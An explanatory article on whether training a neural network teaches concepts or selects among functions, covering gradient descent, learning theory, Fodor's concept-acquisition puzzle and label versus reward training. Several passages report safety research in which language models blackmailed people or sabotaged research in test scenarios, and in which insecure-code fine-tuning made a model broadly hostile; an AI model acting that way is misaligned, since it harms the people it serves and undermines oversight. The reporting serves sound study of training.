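# Does training a neural network teach it concepts or select among functions?

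## What happens to a neural network when it is trained?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training starts with random values for these numbers, measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, and changes every number slightly in the direction that improves the outputs. It repeats the measurement and adjustment many thousands of times. Engineers write this training procedure, but they don't write the resulting program by hand.

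Researchers agree on the arithmetic of training but describe the process in two ways. Some say it teaches the network concepts, such as what a cat looks like or why blackmail is wrong. Others say it searches a space of possible functions and keeps one that scores well.

### A family of functions

In *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”*, the AI-safety researcher Ajeya Cotra introduces neural networks as templates with many blanks to be filled in with numbers. The formula for a straight line, y = a·x + b, is a much simpler template with only two blanks, a and b. Filling in a = 2 and b = 1 gives one particular function, a complete mapping from inputs to outputs, and filling in other numbers gives a different function.

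3Blue1Brown's *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn*, a lesson from a mathematics education site, uses a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The input is the brightness of 784 pixels. These numbers pass through two middle layers of 16 "neurons" each to ten outputs, one for each digit. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The network has 13,002 weights, including the constants.

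A neural network is usually written as f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is the list of all the weights. The network's wiring determines an enormous family of functions, and θ picks out one of them. Cotra cites a theorem that a large enough network can represent virtually any mapping from one list of numbers to another, given the right weights. Many settings of θ produce the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change any output.

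Training starts from a randomly chosen function in this family. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the developers of the language model OLMo 2 drew every parameter from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02, so about 95 per cent of them began between −0.04 and 0.04. They chose this method because training soon became unstable in their tests when they used the scheme from an earlier OLMo model. A newly initialised network already computes a function, but a useless one. Given a picture of a 3, the untrained digit network produces a meaningless pattern across its ten outputs.

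### Loss, gradient, step

To improve the weights, the trainer needs a measure of how bad they are, called the loss. The digit network should output 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the other nine. Its loss on one image is the sum of the squared differences between these values and its actual outputs, and the full loss is the average over tens of thousands of images. Since the images stay fixed, the loss depends only on the weights.

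The gradient is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry is a slope: how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased a little while all the others stayed put. Moving every weight against its slope lowers the loss fastest, so the rule for one step is

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient.

Repeating this rule is called gradient descent. In practice, trainers estimate the gradient from a small batch of examples at a time, which is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Cotra compares it with the cruder method of trying random changes to the weights and keeping the best. With billions of weights, that would take far too many tries, whereas the gradient gives the most helpful small change directly.

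Backpropagation is the algorithm that computes the gradient. The software runs the network forwards on an example and stores the value of every neuron. Then it works backwards from the loss, one layer at a time, using the chain rule of calculus. To get the slope for a weight, it multiplies the value that entered the connection by the rate at which the loss changes with the connection's output. One backward pass gives the slopes for all the weights.

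### One step by hand

Suppose a network has two weights and no non-linear function, so it computes f(x) = w₂·w₁·x. The first weight multiplies the input and the second multiplies the result. The weights start at random values, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.2. There is one training example, with input 1 and target output 1. The loss is ½(f − 1)² and the step size is 0.1.

- Output: 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.1. The error, f − 1, is −0.9, and the loss is 0.405.
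- Slope for w₁: error × w₂ × input = −0.9 × 0.2 × 1 = −0.18.
- Slope for w₂: error × w₁ × input = −0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = −0.45.
- New weights: w₁ = 0.5 + 0.018 = 0.518 and w₂ = 0.2 + 0.045 = 0.245.
- New output: 0.245 × 0.518 × 1, or about 0.127. The loss has fallen to about 0.381.

w₂ is a factor in the slope for w₁, and w₁ is a factor in the slope for w₂, so each weight moves in proportion to the current value of the other. Here w₂ moved two and a half times as far as w₁ because w₁ was two and a half times as large as w₂. If both weights had started at exactly zero, both slopes would have been zero and training would not have changed either weight.

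The effect persists over a longer run. The first step raises the output by 0.027, and the tenth raises it by about 0.052 because both weights have grown by then. After twenty steps the output is about 0.90, and the weights settle near 1.05 and 0.95. If training starts instead from w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.5, which computes the same function, the weights settle near 0.95 and 1.05.

This is the smallest case of a deep linear network, which has several layers and no non-linear functions between them. Theorists like such networks because they can often solve the training process exactly. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) report that deep linear networks share many characteristic behaviours with ordinary networks, including that the starting weights strongly influence which solution training reaches.

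### Where labels, next words and rewards come in

The update rule stays the same across very different kinds of training. What differs is the source of the error.

In supervised learning, each input is paired with the desired output, such as an image of a digit with the digit's name. A textbook chapter by Mitchell (1997) describes backpropagation as tuning parameters to fit a set of input-output pairs. Language models are first trained with a variant that doesn't need labels written by people. The network receives the start of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is high if the actual next token had a low probability. In reinforcement learning, the network produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and the update makes that answer more or less likely according to the score, which multiplies the gradient.

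A current language model goes through several kinds of training in turn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, describes the sequence. Pre-training on billions or trillions of examples produces a "base model", which post-training then adapts. Supervised fine-tuning continues training on a chosen set of examples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards outputs that people prefer, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. The stages differ greatly in size. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data, code and intermediate weights for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. They pre-trained the 32-billion-parameter version on about 5.5 trillion tokens, then trained it on 100 billion more that favoured mathematics, code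 and general knowledge, and another 100 billion to extend the length of text it can handle. For the reasoning version, they then used demonstrations with worked reasoning, pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning. The whole run took about 56 days, including nine for post-training. Even so, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used.

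Only the first of these stages starts from random weights. Each later stage starts from the weights the previous one produced, and, as in the two-weight network, the existing weights affect each new change.

### Two descriptions of the same steps

Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every weight, gradient and loss value in a training run. In their view, training is hard to understand because its parts interact in complex ways. This complexity allows for competing summaries of what happens during training.

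*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, is a clear example of describing training as teaching. The researchers wanted to stop a model from misbehaving in fictional test scenarios, for example by blackmailing someone or sabotaging research. They first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant turned down very similar temptations, but the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the responses also gave ethical reasons for refusing, it fell to about 3 per cent. They also tried a dataset in which the *user* faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice. It brought the rate to about 1 per cent, matching the largest set of near-copies of the test with a twenty-eighth of the text. The researchers hypothesised that this dataset "teaches ethical reasoning,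 not just correct answers". The percentages measure behaviour, so they do not establish what changed inside the network.

Cotra instead describes machine learning as "searching over computer programs". She starts with Tic-Tac-Toe, where one could list every possible strategy, play them all against each other, and keep the one that wins most often. Each setting of a network's weights is likewise a candidate, and SGD is a way to look for a good one with less computation. Ringer's *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* applies this idea to reinforcement learning, describing reward as the mechanism that selects parameters. It compares this to breeding the dogs that sit on command without ever rewarding any of them with a biscuit. The description needs care, because gradient descent follows a single path from a single starting point and never lists the candidates. One commenter on *Models Don’t “Get Reward”*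 objected that a naive reading suggests picking evenly among all the random starting points that would end with very low loss, whereas gradient descent is more likely to find solutions that it can reach from a wide region of surrounding weights.

Anthropic's researchers also describe training in terms of selection. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pre-training gives a language model the ability to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In their formal statement, each training example raises the weight of the characters who would have given that answer and lowers the weight of those who would not. In this account, post-training mostly selects from what pre-training has taught, but it also teaches some new things, such as Anthropic's format for calling software tools, which the model has to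 learn from scratch.

People who argue over whether training "teaches" or "selects" often disagree about several things at once: whether what the network learned was available before training, whether the network contains concepts or only produces the right outputs, and whether any concepts it has are the ones the trainer intended.

### What to expect on new inputs

The choice of description matters because training examples cover only a small part of the inputs a network will receive. Suppose a second toy network computes f(x) = a·x + b·x² and is again trained on the single example "input 1, wanted output 1". Any a and b that add up to 1 fit it perfectly. At an input of 1, the slopes of the loss with respect to a and b are equal, so gradient descent changes both by the same amount. If the network starts from a = 0.9 and b = 0, it ends at 0.95 and 0.05, and its output for an input of 2 is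 2.1. If it starts from a = 0 and b = 0.9, its output for 2 is 3.9. Both networks gave 0.9 on the training example at the start and have zero loss at the end, but the first now comes close to returning its input unchanged, while the second comes close to squaring it.

People who think of training as teaching tend to expect the trained behaviour wherever the concept behind the examples applies, and they work on making the examples clearer and more varied. If they think of it as selection instead, they will trust the examples only as a guide to behaviour on similar inputs, and will want to know which of the many functions that fit the examples training is most likely to produce.

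Marks and colleagues discuss the finding that a language model trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests becomes broadly hostile, even on unrelated questions. The broad hostility does not appear if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, although the code is the same. A trainer who looked only at the target outputs would have predicted no difference. The difference makes sense in the persona account, because writing insecure code on request is not a sign of malice.

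Kutasov and colleagues report evidence for both views. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included close imitations of the blackmail test, almost never resorted to blackmail in that test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training included no such imitations. Someone who doubts that training teaches concepts would predict this. However, a model trained on a small set of advice conversations, which looked nothing like the tests, also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour than the models trained on the imitations.

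## What do "learning a concept" and "selecting a function" mean?

In learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies what programs can learn from examples, "learning a concept" and "selecting a function" mean the same thing. A concept is a rule that sorts inputs into members and non-members, so it is a function from inputs to yes or no. A program learns the concept by selecting, from a set of candidate rules, one that agrees with the examples. The title of Mitchell's *Generalization as Search* (1982) refers to this idea.

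Philosophers and psychologists usually use "concept" in a stronger sense, in which someone who has the concept of a cat can think about cats as well as pick them out. They disagree over whether anyone could acquire such a concept by choosing among candidates.

### Learning as elimination

The set of candidate rules is called the hypothesis class. Suppose the inputs are shapes that are red or not, large or small, and round or not, which gives eight possible shapes. The class contains every rule that requires, forbids or ignores each of these properties, such as "red and not large". With three options for each of three properties, there are 27 rules. Labelled examples then eliminate them:

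| Example | Label | Rules that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| red, large, round | yes | 8 |
| red, small, round | yes | 4: "red and round", "red", "round", "everything" |
| not red, large, round | no | 2: "red and round", "red" |
| red, large, not round | no | 1: "red and round" |

Real data contain mistakes, and sometimes no rule in the class fits perfectly. Learners therefore look for the rule with the lowest average loss on the examples, a quantity known as the empirical risk:

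empirical risk of rule h = (1/n) × the sum of loss(h(xᵢ), yᵢ) over the n examples.

If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer as 0, "red" has an empirical risk of 1/4 on the four examples above, "everything" has 2/4, and "red and round" has 0. Choosing the rule with the lowest risk is called empirical risk minimisation. Training a neural network approximates this, where the class consists of all the functions that the network's architecture can compute.

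Four examples were enough here only because the class was small. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to sort eight shapes into yes and no. If the class includes all of them, 16 rules fit the four examples, and for each of the four unseen shapes, eight of those rules give yes and eight give no. Choosing among the 16 therefore requires something besides the data. *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, a section of an online AI textbook, distinguishes restrictions on which rules the class contains from preferences among the rules inside it. For example, a decision tree can represent any yes-or-no rule, but the usual learning methods favour small trees. Large neural networks can also represent a vast range of rules, so their behaviour on new inputs depends heavily on such preferences, which researchers call inductive bias.

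### What a practical learner can find

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, added a limit on computing time. In his definition, a program has learned a concept if it has worked out how to recognise it without being explicitly programmed to do so. A class of concepts is learnable if a single procedure works for every concept in the class, whatever the relative frequencies of the examples. For an accuracy parameter h set by the user, the procedure must, with probability at least 1 − 1/h, produce a rule that never accepts a non-member and misses at most a fraction 1/h of the members. It must also finish in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of h, the number of variables and the size of the rule.

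Valiant illustrates the role of probability with a huge urn of marbles of S kinds, in unknown proportions. He proves that after 2h(S + ln h) random draws, the kinds not yet seen very probably make up less than 1/h of the urn. With ten kinds and h = 100, about 2,900 draws give a 99 per cent chance that the unseen kinds make up less than 1 per cent of the marbles. Some rare kinds may still be missing, but they will seldom come up in later draws.

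A concept can belong to the class and still be infeasible to learn. Valiant's example is an encryption function with a fixed key. The function is easy to compute, so a reasonably small circuit for it exists. But if the code resists attackers who can choose messages and see them encrypted, no feasible procedure can recover the function from examples. So even if some setting of a network's weights computes a function, training may not be able to find it.

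Valiant thought that if learnable classes were as limited as his results suggested, the only way to teach complicated concepts would be to build them from simpler ones. A good teacher would have to identify, name and order the intermediate concepts, much as a programmer does. Rivest and Sloan turned this into a procedure in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*. Their teacher breaks a rule into subconcepts, one for each gate of a logic circuit, and gives labelled examples of one subconcept per lesson. The resulting program outputs either the right answer or "I don't know".

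This is teaching concepts in a literal sense. The digit network in the previous section gets much less guidance, because its labels describe only the final output. If its middle layers come to detect loops or strokes, they do so without any labels for those features.

### Selection and instruction

Immunologists once had a similar dispute. Antibodies are proteins that bind to foreign molecules (antigens), and the body can make them even against artificial substances that its ancestors never encountered. As Gary Cziko's *Without Miracles* recounts, this made it hard to believe that the genes specified every antibody in advance. An "instruction" theory, in which the antigen acts as a template that gives the antibody its shape, seemed more logical. In 1955 Niels Jerne proposed instead that the blood already contains antibodies of many shapes, and that the antigen selects those that happen to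 fit, which the body then produces in quantity.

Jerne compared this with a puzzle in Plato's *Meno*: it makes as little sense to search for what one doesn't know as for what one already knows (quoted in Today in Science History). In the late 1960s he extended the idea to the mind. *The Nature of Consciousness* summarises his question as whether people learn new concepts or whether the environment selects useful ones from an existing array.

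The comparison fits neural networks imperfectly. Jerne's antibodies are physically present in the blood before the antigen arrives, but an untrained network has one setting of its weights and computes one function. The other functions in its "space" are only possibilities that its wiring permits under other weight settings. Even the immune system does more than select existing antibodies, since the cells that an antigen selects then mutate and can produce antibodies that did not exist when the infection began.

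### Fodor's argument

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the best-known argument that nobody learns new concepts, in *The Language of Thought* (1975). He restated it at a symposium thirty years later, of which Niyogi and Snedeker (2005), in *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition*, give a transcript:

1. Learning a concept, if it happens at all, means forming hypotheses and testing them against experience.
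2. Nobody can learn a primitive concept (one that does not consist of other concepts) in this way, because the learner would need that concept to state the hypothesis.
3. Most concepts are primitive.

It follows that people don't learn most of their concepts. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) explains the reasoning with a standard kind of psychology experiment. Participants see objects and have to work out that a "dax" is anything small or red. To do this, they must already be able to think "small", "red" and "or". As they see more objects, they become more confident in some combinations of these concepts and less confident in others, but the possible combinations stay the same. Fodor would say they have changed their beliefs about concepts they already had.

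Rule and Piantadosi point out that the argument also covers neural networks if each setting of the weights counts as a hypothesis. Training changes which setting the network uses but doesn't add to the set of possible settings. *Fodor on concepts* (2013), a post on the linguistics blog Faculty of Language, sums up the point as "no induction without a hypothesis space". Another post on the blog, *Nativism, rationalism and empiricism* (2014), describes all theories of learning as selective in this sense.

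Learning theorists would accept that much, but the step from "the learner could represent this concept" to "the learner already had it" is contentious.

Fodor himself wrote in 1981 that he was "not convinced" by the argument. By 2005 he thought he could drop the third premise, which had attracted most of the criticism. He now argued that being able to think about something as a bachelor is enough to have the concept BACHELOR. To test the hypothesis that "bachelor" means "unmarried man", a learner has to think about unmarried men, and so must already have the concept. The same would hold for any concept, whether or not it has a definition. Fodor added that concepts might still be acquired without being innate, through processes such as imprinting that don't count as learning.

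### Replies to Fodor

Some critics have found the conclusion absurd. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that evolution couldn't have prepared people for every future culture and technology. Rule and Piantadosi reply that this objection shows the original argument has a flaw but doesn't identify it.

One option is to deny that all concept learning is hypothesis testing. At the 2005 symposium, the psychologist Jean Mandler argued that babies have no concepts with which to state a hypothesis, and that they form their first ones by redescribing what they see in simpler terms. She proposed about sixteen innate spatial primitives, such as paths, containers and contact. A baby could form a first concept of an animal by noticing that it starts moving without being touched, responds to other things from a distance, and moves rhythmically. On her account, a seven-month-old looking at a dog thinks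 "animal" and acquires the concept "dog" months later. In *The origins of concepts*, Weiskopf (2008) describes several other mechanisms that generate new primitive concepts, and argues that they count as learning because the learner has good reasons for using them.

The psychologist Susan Carey proposes that children might build the concept of number through a process she calls "Quinian bootstrapping". Children first learn "one, two, three, four" as a list of words with no numerical meaning. They can also represent small sets of objects. They match the first few words to those sets and then generalise the pattern, so that each further word stands for one more object than the word before. The resulting concept goes beyond what the word list or the small sets could express alone.

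Georges Rey, a philosopher, replied that the children must have had the raw ability to represent numbers all along. In his view, bootstrapping made this ability usable but didn't extend what they could in principle represent. Carey answered that this makes the notion of possessing a concept "unproblematic, but empty", because even people who reject innate concepts agree that every concept a child ends up with was a possible outcome of development. Her objection applies equally to networks. In Rey's sense, a large untrained network would possess every concept its wiring can represent, including those that no training run would ever find.

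In *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, Deigan (2021) accepts that learning is hypothesis testing but denies that this makes it circular. Someone who draws ball number 58 at random from a bag of 10,000 has drawn that ball without being able to draw it on purpose. Many models of human learning generate hypotheses by random sampling, so a learner could stumble on a hypothesis containing a new concept, test it, and only then become able to use the concept reliably. As Rule and Piantadosi note, this works only for learners that rely on chance in the right way. SGD has a random start and random batches, but it doesn't sample complete hypotheses.

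Rule and Piantadosi base their own reply on the limits of real minds. A mind that can combine at most five symbols at once can't directly form an idea that needs six. But it can group the six symbols into two chunks of three, name each chunk, and combine the two names. So a learner can gain concepts that were previously beyond it, even though a mind with unlimited memory could have expressed them from the beginning.

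They also argue that possession is a matter of degree, and propose measuring it as T − R, where T is the total information needed to specify a concept and R is the information a learner still has to get from outside. They illustrate this with word processors that can all display any text. The text of *The Hobbit* contains about 587,000 bits of information. With an ordinary keyboard, the typist has to supply nearly all of it. If the program instead has nineteen unlabelled buttons, one for each chapter, the user only has to supply their order, which takes log₂(19!), or about 57 bits. Both programs could produce the book from the start, but only the one with the buttons already contained most of its information.

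With the measure, we can ask how much of a concept a neural network got from its training data, instead of only whether the concept was "already there". A pre-trained language model may need very little new data to start using a concept that a randomly initialised network would need billions of words to acquire.

### New features, same outputs

Fodor's first argument also assumes that a concept with no simpler concepts inside it has no parts. Rule and Piantadosi compare concepts with computer files. A text file is made of bits, not smaller text files. Concepts could likewise be built from computations that are not themselves concepts.

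Clatterbuck and Gentry, in *Learning incommensurate concepts*, propose that some kinds of learning transform the features a learner uses to describe the world, and so change which things count as similar. The philosopher Cameron Buckner had made a related case for deep networks in *Empiricism without Magic* (2018). He argues that each layer of an image network converts its input into a form that depends less on irrelevant variation, such as an object's position or the viewing angle. Pictures of chairs can have very different pixels, but the network's representations of them become more alike from layer to layer. Buckner calls this "transformational abstraction" and thinks it supports the empiricist view that general concepts can come from experience of particular things.

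A tiny network shows the effect. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1, and the concept is "exactly one input is on". No weighted sum of the two inputs with a single cut-off can separate the members from the non-members. Network A solves the problem with two middle neurons:

- a₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), which counts the inputs that are on
- a₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is active only when both are on
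- output = a₁ − 2a₂

Network B does it differently:

- b₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), which is active when only the first input is on
- b₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), which is active when only the second is on
- output = b₁ + b₂

| Inputs | a₁, a₂ | Output of A | b₁, b₂ | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

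The inputs 1, 0 and 0, 1 produce the same activations in the middle layer of network A. In network B, they produce different activations, while the two non-members produce the same ones. Yet the two networks give the same output for every possible input, so they compute the same function and no test of their outputs could distinguish them.

### Tests of having a concept

Psychologists often treat sorting as the test of having a concept. Fodor (2004) quotes Paul Bloom's summary that knowing a word's meaning involves telling the things it applies to from the things it doesn't. By that standard, pigeons can have the concept of a triangle, since they learn for a reward to peck at triangles and ignore squares and circles. Peter Carruthers uses this example in *The Case for Innate Concepts*, where the ability to discriminate is one of at least three things he says "having a concept" can mean.

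Fodor thought the sorting test had the explanation backwards, because people sort triangles by thinking about which things are triangles, so sorting is only a sign that they have the concept. His standard is hard to apply to a neural network, because there is no agreed test for whether a network thinks about triangles. Some tests, however, require more than correct answers on familiar examples.

In the simplest sense, learning a concept means using it correctly on new cases. A program that stores its training examples in a table will label all of them correctly but fail on unfamiliar inputs. A network that keeps getting new cases right must have picked up some regularity in the examples, though it may not be the one the trainer intended.

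Another test is whether a network can reuse its internal representation for a different task, which can't be determined from its outputs on the original task. Suppose the trainer now wants to detect "both inputs are on". In network A, neuron a₂ already does this, so a new output could copy it. Network B's middle layer can't be used to detect this, because b₁ and b₂ are both zero whether both inputs are on or both are off.

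Researchers can also alter a representation and see whether the behaviour changes as expected. Holding a₂ at zero changes network A's output for 1, 1 from 0 to 2 and leaves its other three outputs the same, so the network relies on a₂ when both inputs are on. Merely finding a neuron that tracks a property is weaker evidence, since the rest of the network might not use that neuron's output.

A network that passes all of these tests has a concept in the richer sense that matters for the dispute about training. It has an internal representation that it reuses across inputs and that affects its outputs. Passing doesn't show that the network thinks about the concept in Fodor's sense. A network can also pass the tests only partly, because a representation may work for some tasks and inputs and fail for others.

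### Three separate questions

The result of training could have been "available" beforehand in three senses. The first is that some setting of the weights computes the function, which is true of anything the network ever learns and so is not very informative. The second is that training could find that setting with a realistic amount of data and computation, which is false of Valiant's encryption functions. The third is that the starting network already contained the useful parts, as the blood already contains the antibodies in Jerne's theory. Only the third sense would make training resemble selection from an existing stock.

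*Does the trained network contain concepts, or does it only give the right outputs?* Networks A and B show why the network's answers can't settle this. Settling it requires looking inside the network or giving it a new task.

A network can learn a concept other than the one its trainer meant. After the third example in the table of shapes, both "red" and "red and round" fit the data. A network trained on those three examples could form a reliable representation of redness, use it in other tasks and rely on it for its answers, even though the trainer wanted "red and round". A lookup table with the correct answer for all eight shapes would do what the trainer wanted without containing any concept in the richer sense.

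## Do labels and rewards tell the network different things?

A label gives the network the right output, while a reward only scores the output the network produced. Yet in their simplest forms, supervised and reinforcement learning use gradients of the same form, and two substitutions turn one formula into the other.

### From one update to the other

Suppose a network assigns a probability p(y | x) to every possible output y for an input x, as a language model does. Supervised learning makes the correct output y* more likely by following the gradient of its log-probability, written ∇ log p:

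label update = step size × ∇ log p(y* | x)

Reinforcement learning has no y*. It tries to raise the average reward, J = Σ p(y | x) × r(y), where the sum runs over all possible outputs and r(y) is the reward for output y. The rewards don't depend on the weights, so ∇J = Σ r(y) × ∇p(y | x). The slope of log p is the slope of p divided by p, which means that ∇p = p × ∇ log p. Substituting this gives

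∇J = Σ p(y | x) × r(y) × ∇ log p(y | x)

Each term carries the weight p(y | x), which is how often the network produces that output. A trainer can therefore estimate the sum by letting the network produce an output y and using

reward update = step size × r(y) × ∇ log p(y | x)

Ronald Williams published this rule in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. It takes the update used for labels, replaces the label with the network's own output, and multiplies the update by the score. As Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) point out in *RL's Razor*, if right answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0, this amounts to supervised training on the answers the network got right.

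### Three actions

Suppose a network chooses among three actions. It computes a score for each, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the chosen action has probability p, the slope of log p is 1 − p with respect to that action's score, and minus the other action's probability with respect to each other score.

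All three probabilities start at 1/3, and only action 1 earns a reward of 1. A label saying "action 1" changes the scores in proportion to (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). Under REINFORCE, the change depends on which action the network tries:

| Action tried | Change to the scores | Change with a baseline of 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3, −1/3, −1/3 | 4/9, −2/9, −2/9 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 1/9, −2/9, 1/9 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 1/9, 1/9, −2/9 |
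| Average | 2/9, −1/9, −1/9 | 2/9, −1/9, −1/9 |

On average, the update from rewards points in the same direction as the update from labels, but it is a third as large because the network picks the right action only a third of the time. An unrewarded attempt doesn't change the weights, because its gradient is multiplied by a reward of zero.

Subtracting a baseline from each reward fixes this. Here the baseline is 1/3, the network's current average reward. A rewarded attempt then counts as 2/3 and an unrewarded one as −1/3, so every attempt changes the scores. This difference between reward and baseline is called the advantage. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities always add up to 1, so their slopes add up to zero, and multiplying that sum by a constant still gives zero.

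When exactly one output is right, the average reward update equals the label update multiplied by the network's current probability of producing that output. If that probability is 1/1000, the average reward update is a thousandth the size of the label update, and the network will need about 1,000 attempts before it receives its first reward.

### What each example provides

A reward can reinforce only answers that the network produces. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tried to train a Llama model on a card game with reinforcement learning alone, and every run failed. The model produced long, rambling answers from which the scoring program couldn't extract a solution. The runs worked only after supervised fine-tuning had taught the model the answer format. But exploration can also find good answers that nobody has demonstrated.

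A reward also carries less information than a label. A label that picks one of 1,000 equally likely outputs provides about 10 bits. A right-or-wrong score provides at most one bit, when the network is equally likely to be right or wrong. If the network succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the score provides only about 0.011 bits on average.

When an attempt goes badly, the negative advantage makes that output less likely but doesn't identify a better one. In the table, a failed try of action 2 raises the score of action 3, which is just as wrong. Training on a label also lowers the wrong scores, but it always raises the right one.

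Long answers add the problem of credit assignment. A 1,000-token worked solution used as a demonstration gives the network 1,000 separate targets, while a reward for the final answer gives it one number, which multiplies the gradient for every token. If the network makes a mistake halfway through and recovers, the update makes both the mistake and the recovery more likely. Updates to tokens that appear equally often in good and bad answers tend to cancel out only over many attempts.

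### PPO and GRPO

Language-model developers rarely use REINFORCE in its plain form. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) lets them take several steps on the same batch of answers without changing the network too much. For each token it computes the ratio w between its current probability and its probability when the network wrote the answer. It then maximises

min(w × A, clip(w) × A)

where A is the advantage and clip(w) keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.10. If its advantage is positive, the incentive to raise the probability disappears at 0.12. If its advantage is negative, the incentive to lower it disappears at 0.08. PPO gets its baseline from a second network, the critic, which learns to predict the reward.

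Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the critic. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are right, the right ones get an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the weights. Both methods often include a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

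### Rewards as targets and inputs

In these methods, the reward only scales the gradient and is never an input to the network. This is one reason to doubt the common view that the network learns to want its reward.

Other systems train a network to predict rewards. *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, a forum post that explains neural networks as curve-fitting, describes two. DeepMind's 2013 Atari system trained a network to predict how much future score each action would bring. The Go program AlphaGo used one network to predict good moves and another to predict the result of the game, from −1 to +1. Predicting a reward is close to ordinary supervised learning, with the score or result as the label. A network trained this way must represent something about reward in order to output it.

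Decision transformers use the reward as an input instead. They learn from recorded games to predict the next action, given the situation and the total reward the player went on to collect. The user enters a high total to get good play. Bista's 2026 textbook *Reinforcement Learning* covers value-based methods, policy gradients and sequence modelling in separate chapters.

### Does training on rewards generalise better?

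Chu and colleagues gave the best-known answer. In their card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the test prompt included the new values. In a second task, the model followed route instructions through a city. These used compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. The researchers started from the same fine-tuned model and continued with either more supervised training or PPO, using equal amounts of computation.

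| Test under changed conditions | Start | After more supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation, new directions (accuracy per step) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Card images, red suits after training on black | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation from images, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

Chu and colleagues concluded that supervised fine-tuning tends to memorise its training data while reinforcement learning learns general rules. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning also did better in legal translation, and cites a medical study in which it led to a gain of 8 points on unfamiliar questions.

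Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure and looked for its cause. They trained models on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, using only the correct move as the label. One model solved 98 per cent of ordinary puzzles but none when the prompt renamed the moves, for example "1" for up. They then tested the model with a prompt that asked for numbers and a program that accepted only the old words. It scored 93 per cent, so it could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the instructions, which had been identical in every training example.

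The researchers remedied this by picking random words for the moves in each training example, and the same model then scored between 84 and 92 per cent on the renamed versions. Adding worked reasoning helped with harder puzzles. On a larger grid with two boxes, the success rate was 19 per cent with plain labels, 40 per cent with worked reasoning and 10 per cent with reinforcement learning. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the worked reasoning came from another model that had already been trained by reinforcement learning on the same tasks. Reinforcement learning still did better in one of the card tests, by 37 per cent to 23, when a Llama model was given five cards instead of four.

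How well supervised training generalises also depends on how long it lasts. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 20,480 worked mathematics solutions. After one pass through the data, the model had improved at mathematics but little or not at all at some other tasks. After eight passes, its score on graduate-level science questions had risen from 44.1 to 63.3 per cent and its score on coding problems from 37.5 to 55.1 per cent. Several scores fell before they rose, so a researcher who stopped early would have concluded that the training didn't generalise. The study shows that supervised training can generalise, but it had no reinforcement-learning group, so it doesn't show how the two methods compare.

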